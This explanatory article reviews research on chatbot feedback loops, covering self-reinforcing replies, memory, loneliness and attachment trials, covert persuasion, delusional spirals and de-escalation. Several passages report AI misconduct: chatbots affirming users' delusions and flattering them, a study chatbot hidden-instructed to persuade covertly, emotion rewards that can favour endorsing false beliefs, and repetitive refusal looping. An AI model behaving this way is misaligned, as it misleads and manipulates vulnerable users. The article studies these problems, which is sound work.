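The result for the vulnerable group may not hold for real people, because a language model imitating troubled posts can drift further into their style as its earlier messages influence its later ones. The measure also reflects similarity to posts in those forums, some of which concern daydreaming, rather than how firmly anyone holds a belief.

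### Hiding a model's own replies

A chatbot's influence on itself is easier to test, because researchers can edit what the model reads. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, did this with expressions of distress. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B number puzzles that had no solution and kept telling it its answers were wrong. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. Over eight replies, Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and some later replies broke down into capital letters and pleas to stop.

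The researchers then changed one part of the conversation at a time:

| What Gemma read | Frustration in its replies |
|---|---|
| Rejections and its own earlier replies | About 80% of replies scored 5 or more late in the conversation |
| Rejections, with its earlier replies hidden | About 14% scored 5 or more by the fifth reply |
| Neutral prompts such as "Continue", with its earlier replies visible | Average stayed at about 1.7 |
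| The whole history, pasted into one user message | 77% scored 5 or more by the eighth reply |

Hiding Gemma's earlier replies removed most of the severe frustration, although the user's messages were just as discouraging. This is causal evidence that the replies contributed to its later outbursts. But they were not enough to start the frustration on their own, because it stayed flat when the user simply told the model to continue. The delusional chat logs show a similar pattern, in which the user's messages have a sharp effect and the chatbot's own messages prolong it.

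In the last condition, similar text inside a user's message had about the same effect on Gemma as earlier text formatted as Gemma's own turns. "Self-influence" therefore describes where the text came from, and need not involve the model trying to stay consistent with itself.

Hiding the replies removed both their emotional tone and the record of Gemma's failed attempts at the puzzle. A calm list of those attempts might have produced some of the same frustration. The size of the effect is also unusual, since fewer than 1 per cent of eight-turn conversations with models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families reached a score of 5.

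Extra training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies reduced Gemma's rate of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 per cent. But when Soligo and colleagues had the retrained model continue an extremely frustrated reply from partway through, 38 per cent of its continuations still scored 5 or more for frustration. The training was much better at preventing frustration than at helping the model recover from it.

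A similar experiment on ordinary tasks found that a chatbot's earlier replies usually have only a weak influence on its later ones, but are occasionally decisive. Li and colleagues replayed 2,973 conversations about coding, mathematics and other tasks, replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged". The models' final scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set, the gain was almost identical whether the placeholder was short or as long as the original reply, so the shorter text alone does not explain the gain.

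The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7 per cent of the conversations at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these conversations might have improved just from regenerating the later replies, without the edit, but in a check with one model the edits gave an extra benefit.

Both experiments kept the user's messages fixed. This isolates the chatbot's influence on itself well, but it also means that the experiments, like the activation-capping replays, cannot show how a real user would have responded to different replies. They therefore cannot settle the dispute about delusions.

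### Does the latest message or the long history matter more?

The importance of self-influence seems to conflict with measurements along the Assistant Axis, where a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message.

Part of the conflict disappears because one analysis measures what kind of character a model is playing, as a position on the axis, and the other measures what it endorses. A chatbot could affirm a false discovery like Allan Brooks's in a professional voice and stay close to the assistant end of the axis, while each of its messages made the next endorsement more likely.

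The analyses' short-term results are also consistent. In the equations fitted by Mehta and colleagues, a user's latest endorsement has a stronger effect on the reply (1.25) than the chatbot's own latest endorsement (0.95). The chatbot's influence on itself exceeds the user's only when endorsements accumulate. They had less opportunity to accumulate in the Assistant Axis study's short, simulated conversations than in real histories of thousands of messages.

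The analyses also differ in how much they record about the user's message. The Assistant Axis study used a detailed numerical representation of its meaning, while Mehta and colleagues used a yes-or-no label for endorsement. Suppose the teacher asks which frequency his microphones should record to catch the birds' messages. A labeller might not count that as an endorsement, although the question takes the idea for granted. If the chatbot then endorses the idea again, an analysis using the yes-or-no label will attribute this to the chatbot's earlier endorsements, while one using the detailed representation can attribute it to the question.

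The Gemma experiment avoids this difficulty because the user's latest message was the same kind of brief rejection whether or not the model could see its earlier replies. Severe frustration was far more common when it could, so the latest message cannot fully explain that behaviour, at least in that model.

The two influences are harder to separate in real conversations. The teacher may be asking about frequencies only because the chatbot suggested microphones several replies earlier. One analysis counts the result as the user's influence and the other as the chatbot's, even though both contributed to the idea.

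## Effects over weeks and months

Starting a new conversation removes most of the chatbot's side of the loop. Suppose the retired teacher closes his chat about the blackbirds and opens another the next morning. The chatbot's earlier replies no longer influence it, but the teacher still believes what he believed the night before. If his first message asks what the birds were warning him about, the new chat begins close to where the old one stopped.

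### What carries over to the next conversation

A user's mood may last for hours, and habits and beliefs for much longer. Software can also preserve some of what shapes a chatbot's replies, through stored notes or summaries of past chats and instructions the user saves. In ChatGPT, for example, users can save information about themselves and describe how it should respond. Some users copy text into a new chat themselves, like the person in Moore and colleagues' study who pasted in a message to restore a chatbot's personality. Without any of these, the old chat's wording, tone and framing can reach a new chat only through what the user remembers and types again.

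A stored summary leaves out most of a conversation, so its effect depends on what it keeps. A summary of the office worker's Sunday evening conversation would do little harm if it recorded that she was anxious about an unexplained meeting. But if it recorded that she was facing dismissal, it would turn a guess into background information for later chats, with no sign that the chatbot had encouraged the guess.

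In short trials, giving a chatbot memory of its users has had little effect on how they feel about it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot received a running summary of earlier sessions, another received a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third received neither. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups.

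Chatbot memory may have led people to reveal more. The number of personal details they shared rose by about 0.16 per session without memory or a profile and by 0.25 with memory, although the memory group did not report being more open. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, but people still felt slightly more understood over time by both an affirming and a neutral chatbot. Familiarity can therefore grow even when only the user remembers past conversations.

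These trials provide less evidence about how memory affects a delusional spiral. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model escalate the emotional content of conversations, so they instructed every version not to do this. A summary also preserves much less than the hundreds of earlier messages that made delusional replies more common in *DelusionEval*.

### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or a free choice).

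By the end of the month, people were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Something else, such as a holiday, may have been responsible.

Random assignment does show that the version of the chatbot affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. People who could choose their own topics talked for about a minute longer than the others.

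The table gives the estimated differences at the end of the month, adjusted for starting levels and time spent with the chatbot. Emotional dependence includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use means excessive or compulsive use.

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
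| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are small. They are also weaker evidence of cause and effect than random assignment would normally provide, because they are adjusted for time spent talking, which the voice itself affected. Someone who talked for six minutes a day by text was keener than most of the text group, while someone who did so with the engaging voice was about average for that group. The adjustment matches these two people even though they may differ in other ways.

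People who chose to talk for longer were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This pattern appeared in all the versions, but the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Long conversations may have made people lonelier, or people who were having a bad month may have talked more.

People in the trial expressed similar levels of feeling to the engaging voice and the neutral one, although the engaging voice sounded happier and used more positive language. They disclosed most about themselves by text. The trial therefore also gives little support to the idea that an emotional chatbot always leads users to express more emotion.

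An accompanying report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), tracked everyday use by about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. It used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as requests for support or the chatbot's use of pet names. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. These rates did not differ meaningfully between users with and without saved instructions.

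The rates stayed level or fell over time for most users but rose for a small group. Some decline was likely in any case, because people entered the study on a day when they were among the 1,000 most active voice users. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in users' lives caused the increases.

### Loneliness as a cause and a result

A lonely person has more reason to talk to a chatbot, and time spent with a chatbot can replace time with other people. If both effects occur, they form a loop that runs over months. Phang and colleagues found signs of each in the 28-day trial. People who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and those who used it more tended to show a larger fall in socialising (−0.217).

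Even if both correlations reflect cause and effect, the average loop is weak. Someone who started one standard deviation below average in socialising would be expected to use ChatGPT 0.09 standard deviations more, and that extra use would go with a further fall in socialising of only about 0.02 standard deviations (0.09 × 0.217). But people who started with low scores tended to socialise more by the end, probably in part because unusually low scores tend to be followed by more typical ones. The loop could still be much stronger for a few heavy users.

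A longer study, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found evidence for both directions. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt less connected on a broader measure of social connection went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

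The evidence for the two halves of the loop therefore comes from different measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn finds it intuitive that lonely people turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn urge caution about both results because their analyses were exploratory.

A trial with a comparison activity found no such harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games were found to be more habit-forming. The trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a small effect.

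A chatbot may also change how satisfying people find human company without changing how much of it they have. After three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users of the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with others. The difference in satisfaction seems to have come partly from users comparing other people with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the affirming group the gap was 0.13 points.

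A separate experiment by the same team suggests how this could become a loop. After one conversation with an affirming chatbot, people expected that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them, and felt less need to discuss the problem further. Someone who then doesn't call a friend loses a chance to find out that the friend would have understood.

### When wanting outlasts liking

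People can grow more attached to a chatbot even as they enjoy it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 2,028 adults in the UK. The researchers adjusted the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to vary how relationship-seeking it was, meaning how inclined it was to show personality, simulate emotion and express interest in a bond. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal matters or about UK politics.

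At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of this rise came in the final week of the trial, so it may partly reflect people's approaching loss of access rather than a steady build-up.

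The temporary lift in mood after talking to a relationship-seeking version also shrank over the month, and these versions did not detectably improve emotional or social health. Training on ratings of single conversations could therefore favour a style that people later tire of. The most extreme relationship-seeking version was less popular than a moderate one from the start, so adding warmth did not always increase attachment.

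Kirk and colleagues classify 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. But about 28 per cent would show this pattern even if the two trends were unrelated, since wanting rose for about 68 per cent of participants and liking fell for about 41 per cent. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

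Memory again had limited effects. Access to earlier chats made the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend than a tool, but did not make it more engaging or change people's well-being. Relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory, so a warm manner can make people feel remembered.

People's feeling of being understood declined by 1.7 points a week in Kirk and colleagues' trial but grew slightly over time in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which could explain the difference.

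### How people describe a delusional spiral

None of these trials was designed to produce a delusional spiral, so most of the evidence on how one develops over months comes from people who have been through it. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community for an hour or more each.

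Many users had started with practical tasks, such as office work or writing. One described using the chatbot "as a resource tool" before the conversations turned into "emotional venting". Each new use gave people another reason to return, whether for company, role-play or an ambitious joint project.

The spirals often deepened as people worked on a complex subject such as quantum physics, cryptography or philosophy. The chatbot praised their ideas and sometimes became an "intellectual authority" to them. One participant described it as "planting seeds of grandiosity", and another saw it as a shortcut to being remembered and discovered. Several came to believe the chatbot was alive or sentient, and some formed romantic attachments they hadn't been looking for.

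According to Yang and colleagues, people then publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to patent their ideas, while some lost sleep and money. They also dismissed relatives' concerns. Losing sleep and outside opinions could both strengthen the loop, because a tired person is less able to question the idea and fewer other people are left to question it.

The interviews give less detail about how people got out of a spiral. One participant said, "I was just wrong," and another began doing things unrelated to technology. One tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. One person kept using chatbots after leaving a spiral, saying they were too productive with them to stop.

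These accounts depend on memory, and people in a support community may have learned to describe their experiences in similar terms. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses a larger collection of 185 reports of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others who knew the user. These reports differ from the earlier accounts on how harmful use begins, with companionship the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20 per cent, closely followed by creativity or leisure. Only 8 reports described a recovery and 30 described continuing symptoms, so the outcome of most cases is unknown.

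### Eight weeks of covert argument

If a chatbot's influence accumulated, weeks of gentle persuasion should change people's minds more than one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people in the United States. The researchers built a chatbot service and let people get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

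The chatbot could raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| Type of persuasion | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
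| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert version had few chances to argue, because basic income came up in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. The researchers had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

But the rarity of covert arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one because of the hidden instructions, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants in the top third for openings in their earlier chats received more than twice as many arguments as those in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The effect also didn't clearly build up over seven weekly surveys. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, so many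 of the covert arguments may have been too brief to matter.

The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In another part of the study, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it positively. Attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, more than six times the covert effect.

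Participants with the covert version were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would therefore risk losing users.

### Why attachment and political opinion may differ

The experiment on basic income tested repeated exposure more than a feedback loop. If a person planning a budget ignores the chatbot's sentence about basic income, the argument doesn't affect their next message and the loop stops. But someone who tells a chatbot about a lonely evening is responding to it on the subject that strengthens their attachment to it, and may do so again the next night. Attachment can also grow from being listened to, whatever the topic.

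In one trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics with a chatbot. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more. Between the first week and the fourth, the gap in reliance grew from 7.2 to 10.1 points, and the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal information grew from 4.2 to 9.3 points. Because the topics were randomly assigned, these differences are good evidence that personal conversations build up reliance in a way that political ones don't.

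Another difference is that the covert version argued against what people already thought, while the chatbot in a delusional spiral usually supports the user's idea. But agreement alone may not strengthen a political view. In experiments in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, chatbots instructed to weaken people's views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but chatbots instructed to strengthen those views had no detectable effect.

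One possible reason is that political views meet support and opposition outside the chat, from news, friends and parties, while a private theory developed with a chatbot may meet neither. The teacher would probably soon forget a passing remark about basic income, but he would see the blackbirds in the garden every morning and think of his theory again.

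## De-escalation: what slows or reverses a spiral

A chatbot can change how much each exchange adds to the retired teacher's worry, what other information reaches him and how long the conversation lasts. It can't remove the source of the worry, because he sees the blackbirds every morning.

Lowering a user's alarm once doesn't necessarily lower the gain of the loop, so alarm can build again. Suppose a calming exercise brings alarm down from 40 to 20 on the 100-point scale. If the gain is still 1.2, alarm is back above 40 after four exchanges. If the chatbot's later replies lower the gain to 0.8, alarm falls to about 8 over the same four exchanges.

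### Acknowledging, asking and slowing down

Suppose the teacher writes at three in the morning that he can't sleep, that the birds fell silent the moment he stepped outside, and that they are warning him about something. An escalating reply might be, "You can hear something most people have forgotten how to hear. What do you think they're preparing you for?" This treats the warning as real and tells him he is special for receiving it. His next message will probably contain a theory about what is coming.

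A calmer reply might be, "That sounds frightening, especially at this hour. I don't think the birds are warning you. They often go quiet when somebody walks into a garden. Have there been mornings when they went quiet and nothing happened? You don't have to work it out tonight."

The opening acknowledges his fear, so he doesn't need to describe it more dramatically to get a response. Acknowledging fear backfires mainly when the sympathy sounds like agreement, and the next sentence prevents that.

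A grounding question directs attention to something the user can check. It makes the user's next message more likely to contain an observation than an interpretation. But a user with a theory about birds may remember only the mornings that fit it, and a question that assumes the theory is true, such as what the birds want, reinforces it. A chatbot can also sound sober while staying on the subject for too long. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one rater noted that GPT-5 had de-escalated a user's more delusional impulses. Another complained that it tried to separate the possible from the insane but "still keeps entertaining the ideas".

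In a typed chat, a chatbot can slow the conversation down by giving a short reply with one question and no offer to do more. This gives the user time to sleep or talk to someone else. Slowing down is wrong if the user is in immediate danger, and a long unexplained pause can look like a fault or a loss of interest.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledges the fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests naming five things the user can see. But it is more than 300 words long, which is a lot for someone who is panicking. It ends by asking which part feels most frightening, which shows concern but leads the user back to the fear that the exercise was meant to interrupt.

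### Returning to a task and correcting a mistake

A bounded task gives the conversation an end point and makes it more practical. The teacher could record every day for two weeks, rainy or dry, whether the birds were quiet and whether it rained. In the Assistant Axis experiments, practical requests also kept models close to their usual assistant character. Activation capping is meant to produce the same effect by limiting the model's internal activations.

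The task must be able to show that the belief is wrong. Designing a microphone network is also a practical task, but it assumes the theory is true and gives the teacher more to lose if it fails. Suddenly switching to a checklist can also feel dismissive to someone who has just confided in the chatbot.

Correcting an earlier reply is harder because the user may already have built on it, and the mistake remains in the context. The chatbot needs to identify the mistake, for example by writing, "I told you that gardens like yours could change how the country forecasts storms. I had no basis for that." Retreating to a vague statement such as "there are many possibilities" does not correct the mistake.

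Anthropic tested whether its models could change course partway through a conversation. It took real conversations that users had shared as feedback and had newer models continue them as if the older models' replies were their own. In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 per cent for the older Opus 4.1.

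The same models did much worse in a similar test for sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37 per cent. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but the company still saw considerable room for improvement. It attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback. Users sometimes found this pushback excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus 4.5. These models date from 2025, but developers still have to choose between warmth and correction.

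A correction can also fail because it doesn't last. When Micky Small's soulmate didn't appear at the beach, ChatGPT briefly apologised and then went back to speaking as Solara. The apology may even have made the character seem more honest.

### Pointing to other people

Another person brings information and reactions that the chatbot has not shaped. A neighbour who has watched the same birds can tell the teacher that they go quiet whenever her cat is out. In a crisis, a person can also stay with the user or call for help. But the user may take the suggestion to talk to someone else as rejection and stop confiding in anyone.

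Referral is especially important when someone mentions suicide, but the chatbots in the donated logs often failed even to discourage self-harm. Anthropic has since added a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of risk. When it finds them, the website shows a banner with helplines, whatever Claude says in its reply.

For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies. Every conversation began with one of 15 statements, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user refused it, up to ten times. Once the chatbot stopped recommending help, or after the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten messages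 about medieval history.

Every conversation included a referral, almost always in the first reply. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through 9.94 of the ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so through 0.01. Eight chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

After the change of subject, the chatbot recommended outside help again in 53.6 per cent of conversations. This figure includes both chatbots that had never stopped recommending it and chatbots that had stopped and later resumed. The table shows the difference for six of the 17 chatbots.

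| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended help after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that asked about barriers to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 1.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% |
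| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending help after the fewest refusals, so it did worst on that measure alone. But it asked about the user's safety after every refusal and usually recommended help again later. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early but almost never recommended help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help throughout but rarely asked whether the user was safe.

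Chatbots rarely asked why a user was refusing help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0 per cent) asked about barriers to getting it. A user might be worried about the cost, afraid that a helpline will send the police, or discouraged by a bad experience with a doctor. If the user explains why, the chatbot can suggest something different, such as texting a friend, instead of recommending the same helpline again.

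Chatbots that stopped suggesting outside help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17). In one conversation, the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it. "Okay," it replied. "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned outside help. The reply is kind, but it also accepts the role of the user's main confidant, which could make it easier for the user to refuse outside help again.

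Chatbots persisted only modestly longer when the opening statement was more severe, for an average of 4.27 refusals after a stated intention to act compared with 3.01 after a passive wish to be dead. Severity had a much larger effect on whether they returned to the subject. After the change of subject, they recommended help in 68.4 per cent of the cases involving intent and 40.0 per cent of the passive cases.

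Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, and the newer version persisted less in every pair. Average persistence fell most in OpenAI's two pairs, where it roughly halved. This isn't necessarily a step backwards, because nobody has established how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, and insisting ten times could drive a person away. The experiment can't settle this, since its user gave the same scripted refusals whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers also tested the models without the banners and extra instructions that companies may add to their apps.

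### Suggesting a break

A break limits the number of exchanges but doesn't change how strongly each one amplifies the last. It gives the user's mood time to settle and other people a chance to be heard, but if the user reopens the same chat, the chatbot still has the old context. Suggesting a break can backfire when it interrupts a painful disclosure, and users may learn to dismiss a reminder that appears too often.

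OpenAI added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. It has since measured changes in ChatGPT's replies, but its October 2025 results don't isolate the effect of the reminders. The results therefore don't show whether people who see a reminder stop, or whether they feel better when they do.

### Declining without getting stuck

When a chatbot declines a request, it withholds the reply that would have taken the spiral further. For example, it can refuse to write an accusing letter to the teacher's neighbour but still talk about the birds. The refusal stays in the context, which may help keep later replies consistent with it. But if the chatbot only repeats the refusal, the conversation becomes an argument about it.

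*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern "refusal looping". In one example, a user asks why they should care about a shop's loss when the shop has insurance. The chatbot answers that it cannot encourage illegal behaviour. The user argues that nobody is being hurt, and the chatbot repeats the sentence word for word. Each answer is safe by itself, but the second ignores the user's new argument.

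Moralising too early causes a similar problem, as when a chatbot expresses sympathy and then immediately states a rule, such as that stealing is never acceptable, before learning what happened. The chatbot can also make the opposite mistake and agree that one broken vase hardly matters, just to keep the user talking. Deng and colleagues recommend repair instead of termination. The chatbot keeps its boundary but also responds to the user's reason and offers a way forward. For example, it could agree that insurance may cover the cost and then help the user work out what to tell the shop.

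These patterns appeared in 2,980 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama. In half of the conversations, the simulated user followed a schedule that began with mild confusion, then moved to blame, a direct challenge and finally weary detachment. A language model then labelled the breakdowns. The schedule raised the share of conversations with at least one breakdown from 64.4 to 76.9 per cent for GPT-4o, and from 78.9 to 90.9 per cent for Llama 3.

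Escalating users therefore made the chatbots' replies worse. The experiment gives much less evidence that bad replies make users escalate, because the user grew angrier on a schedule, whatever the chatbot wrote. For the same reason, it could not test whether repair calms people down. The models are now old, and the standard for a breakdown was strict, since even "benign" conversations contained one 93 per cent of the time when the user followed the schedule.

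A comparison between two of the models suggests that training for empathy alone is not enough. Emotional-LLaMA, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on emotional support, scored lower than the original on ethical guidance with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 as judges. It scored clearly higher on empathy only when GPT-4o was the judge.

### Ending the conversation

Closing a chat stops that exchange but leaves the user's mood and beliefs as they were. A person who has just revealed something painful may feel abandoned, and anyone can start again with the same chatbot or a different one. Closing the chat is therefore a poor response to a delusional spiral, although it can end abuse.

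Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the main purpose was to protect the models in case they have welfare that matters. Claude may end a chat only when repeated attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger the feature, but Claude kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

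The user can open a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Editing could help de-escalate a conversation because the new branch leaves out everything after that message. But it also lets a user who wants a particular answer keep rewording the question until they get it.

Anthropic's announcement covers only those two models, which now have newer versions, and describes the feature as an ongoing experiment. It gives no figures on how users behave after a chat ends.

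### Training on a simulated user's mood

A developer can also try to make calming replies more likely through training. *RLVER* (2025) describes a method in which a language model plays a user with a particular personality and problem. After each reply, the simulator updates the user's emotion score, from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

reward = final emotion ÷ 100

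*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. The chatbot attempts the same situation several times, and training makes the replies in its better attempts more likely. If four attempts score 20, 40, 60 and 80, the average is 50, so training favours the replies that led to 60 and 80. Because each attempt is scored at the end, a reply that pleases the user now but makes them angrier later can lower the score.

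A second process chooses which simulated users the chatbot practises with. There are 24 types, which differ in how readily they disclose things, how strongly they express distress and how much they trust the chatbot. If p is the share of attempts that succeed with a given type, its basic practice value is:

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The value is 1 when the chatbot succeeds half the time and 0.2 when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Training therefore concentrates on users the chatbot can sometimes help, with some extra practice on types of user that have rarely come up.

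| Version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B | Average final emotion (0–100) | Conversations ending in failure | Human rating (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 53.9 | 29.0% | 2.3 |
| RLVER's method | 72.0 | 15.3% | 3.0 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 79.2 | 11.3% | 3.5 |

In one example, the simulated user is a 23-year-old illustrator whose partner dismisses her work and avoids talking about their future. Her emotion score starts at 40. The untrained model gives general relationship advice, and her score rises to 45. The RLVER model endorses her hostility, telling her that her partner chose to ignore her, and her score falls to 10. The model trained with the new method reframes the conflict as one about her effort and her identity as an artist, then helps her think about what she wants, and her score rises to 98.

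The model that echoed the illustrator's hostility had also been trained on emotion rewards, so rewarding a better mood doesn't reliably teach a chatbot to avoid inflaming anger. The example is a single, selected conversation. The simulator's instructions gave the illustrator a hidden need for recognition and guided reflection, so a reply that met this need was likely to score well. With different instructions, a simulated user might have calmed down on hearing that her partner was worthless.

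Scores on a simulated user's mood are still useful for training because they reflect how a conversation develops, not just whether one reply sounds kind. The improvement also seems to extend beyond the simulator's scores, since three people who rated conversations without knowing which model had produced them preferred the new method's version. But the raters judged empathy, relevance, helpfulness and coherence, not whether the user ended up with more accurate beliefs.

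Rewarding a chatbot only for improving the simulated user's mood is therefore unsafe, because mood can improve as a false belief takes hold. The mood score also covers only the conversation itself, so it leaves out later effects, such as the person losing a night's sleep or no longer calling a friend. A safer reward would penalize any reply that endorsed a false or dangerous claim, even if the reply pleased the simulated user.

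### OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI has made the most extensive published changes to a widely used chatbot. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October it updated GPT-5, working with more than 170 mental health experts to train the model to recognise distress, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs and encourage contact with other people.

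OpenAI measured the results in several ways. In the table, a failing reply is one that did not fully meet the company's own standards.

| Subject | Estimated fall in failing replies in everyday use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Score on difficult automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
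| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians' results are the most informative, because the automated tests check replies against the same standards that OpenAI used to train the model. But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. All the measurements cover only what ChatGPT wrote, not whether users became calmer, gave up a false belief or contacted anyone.

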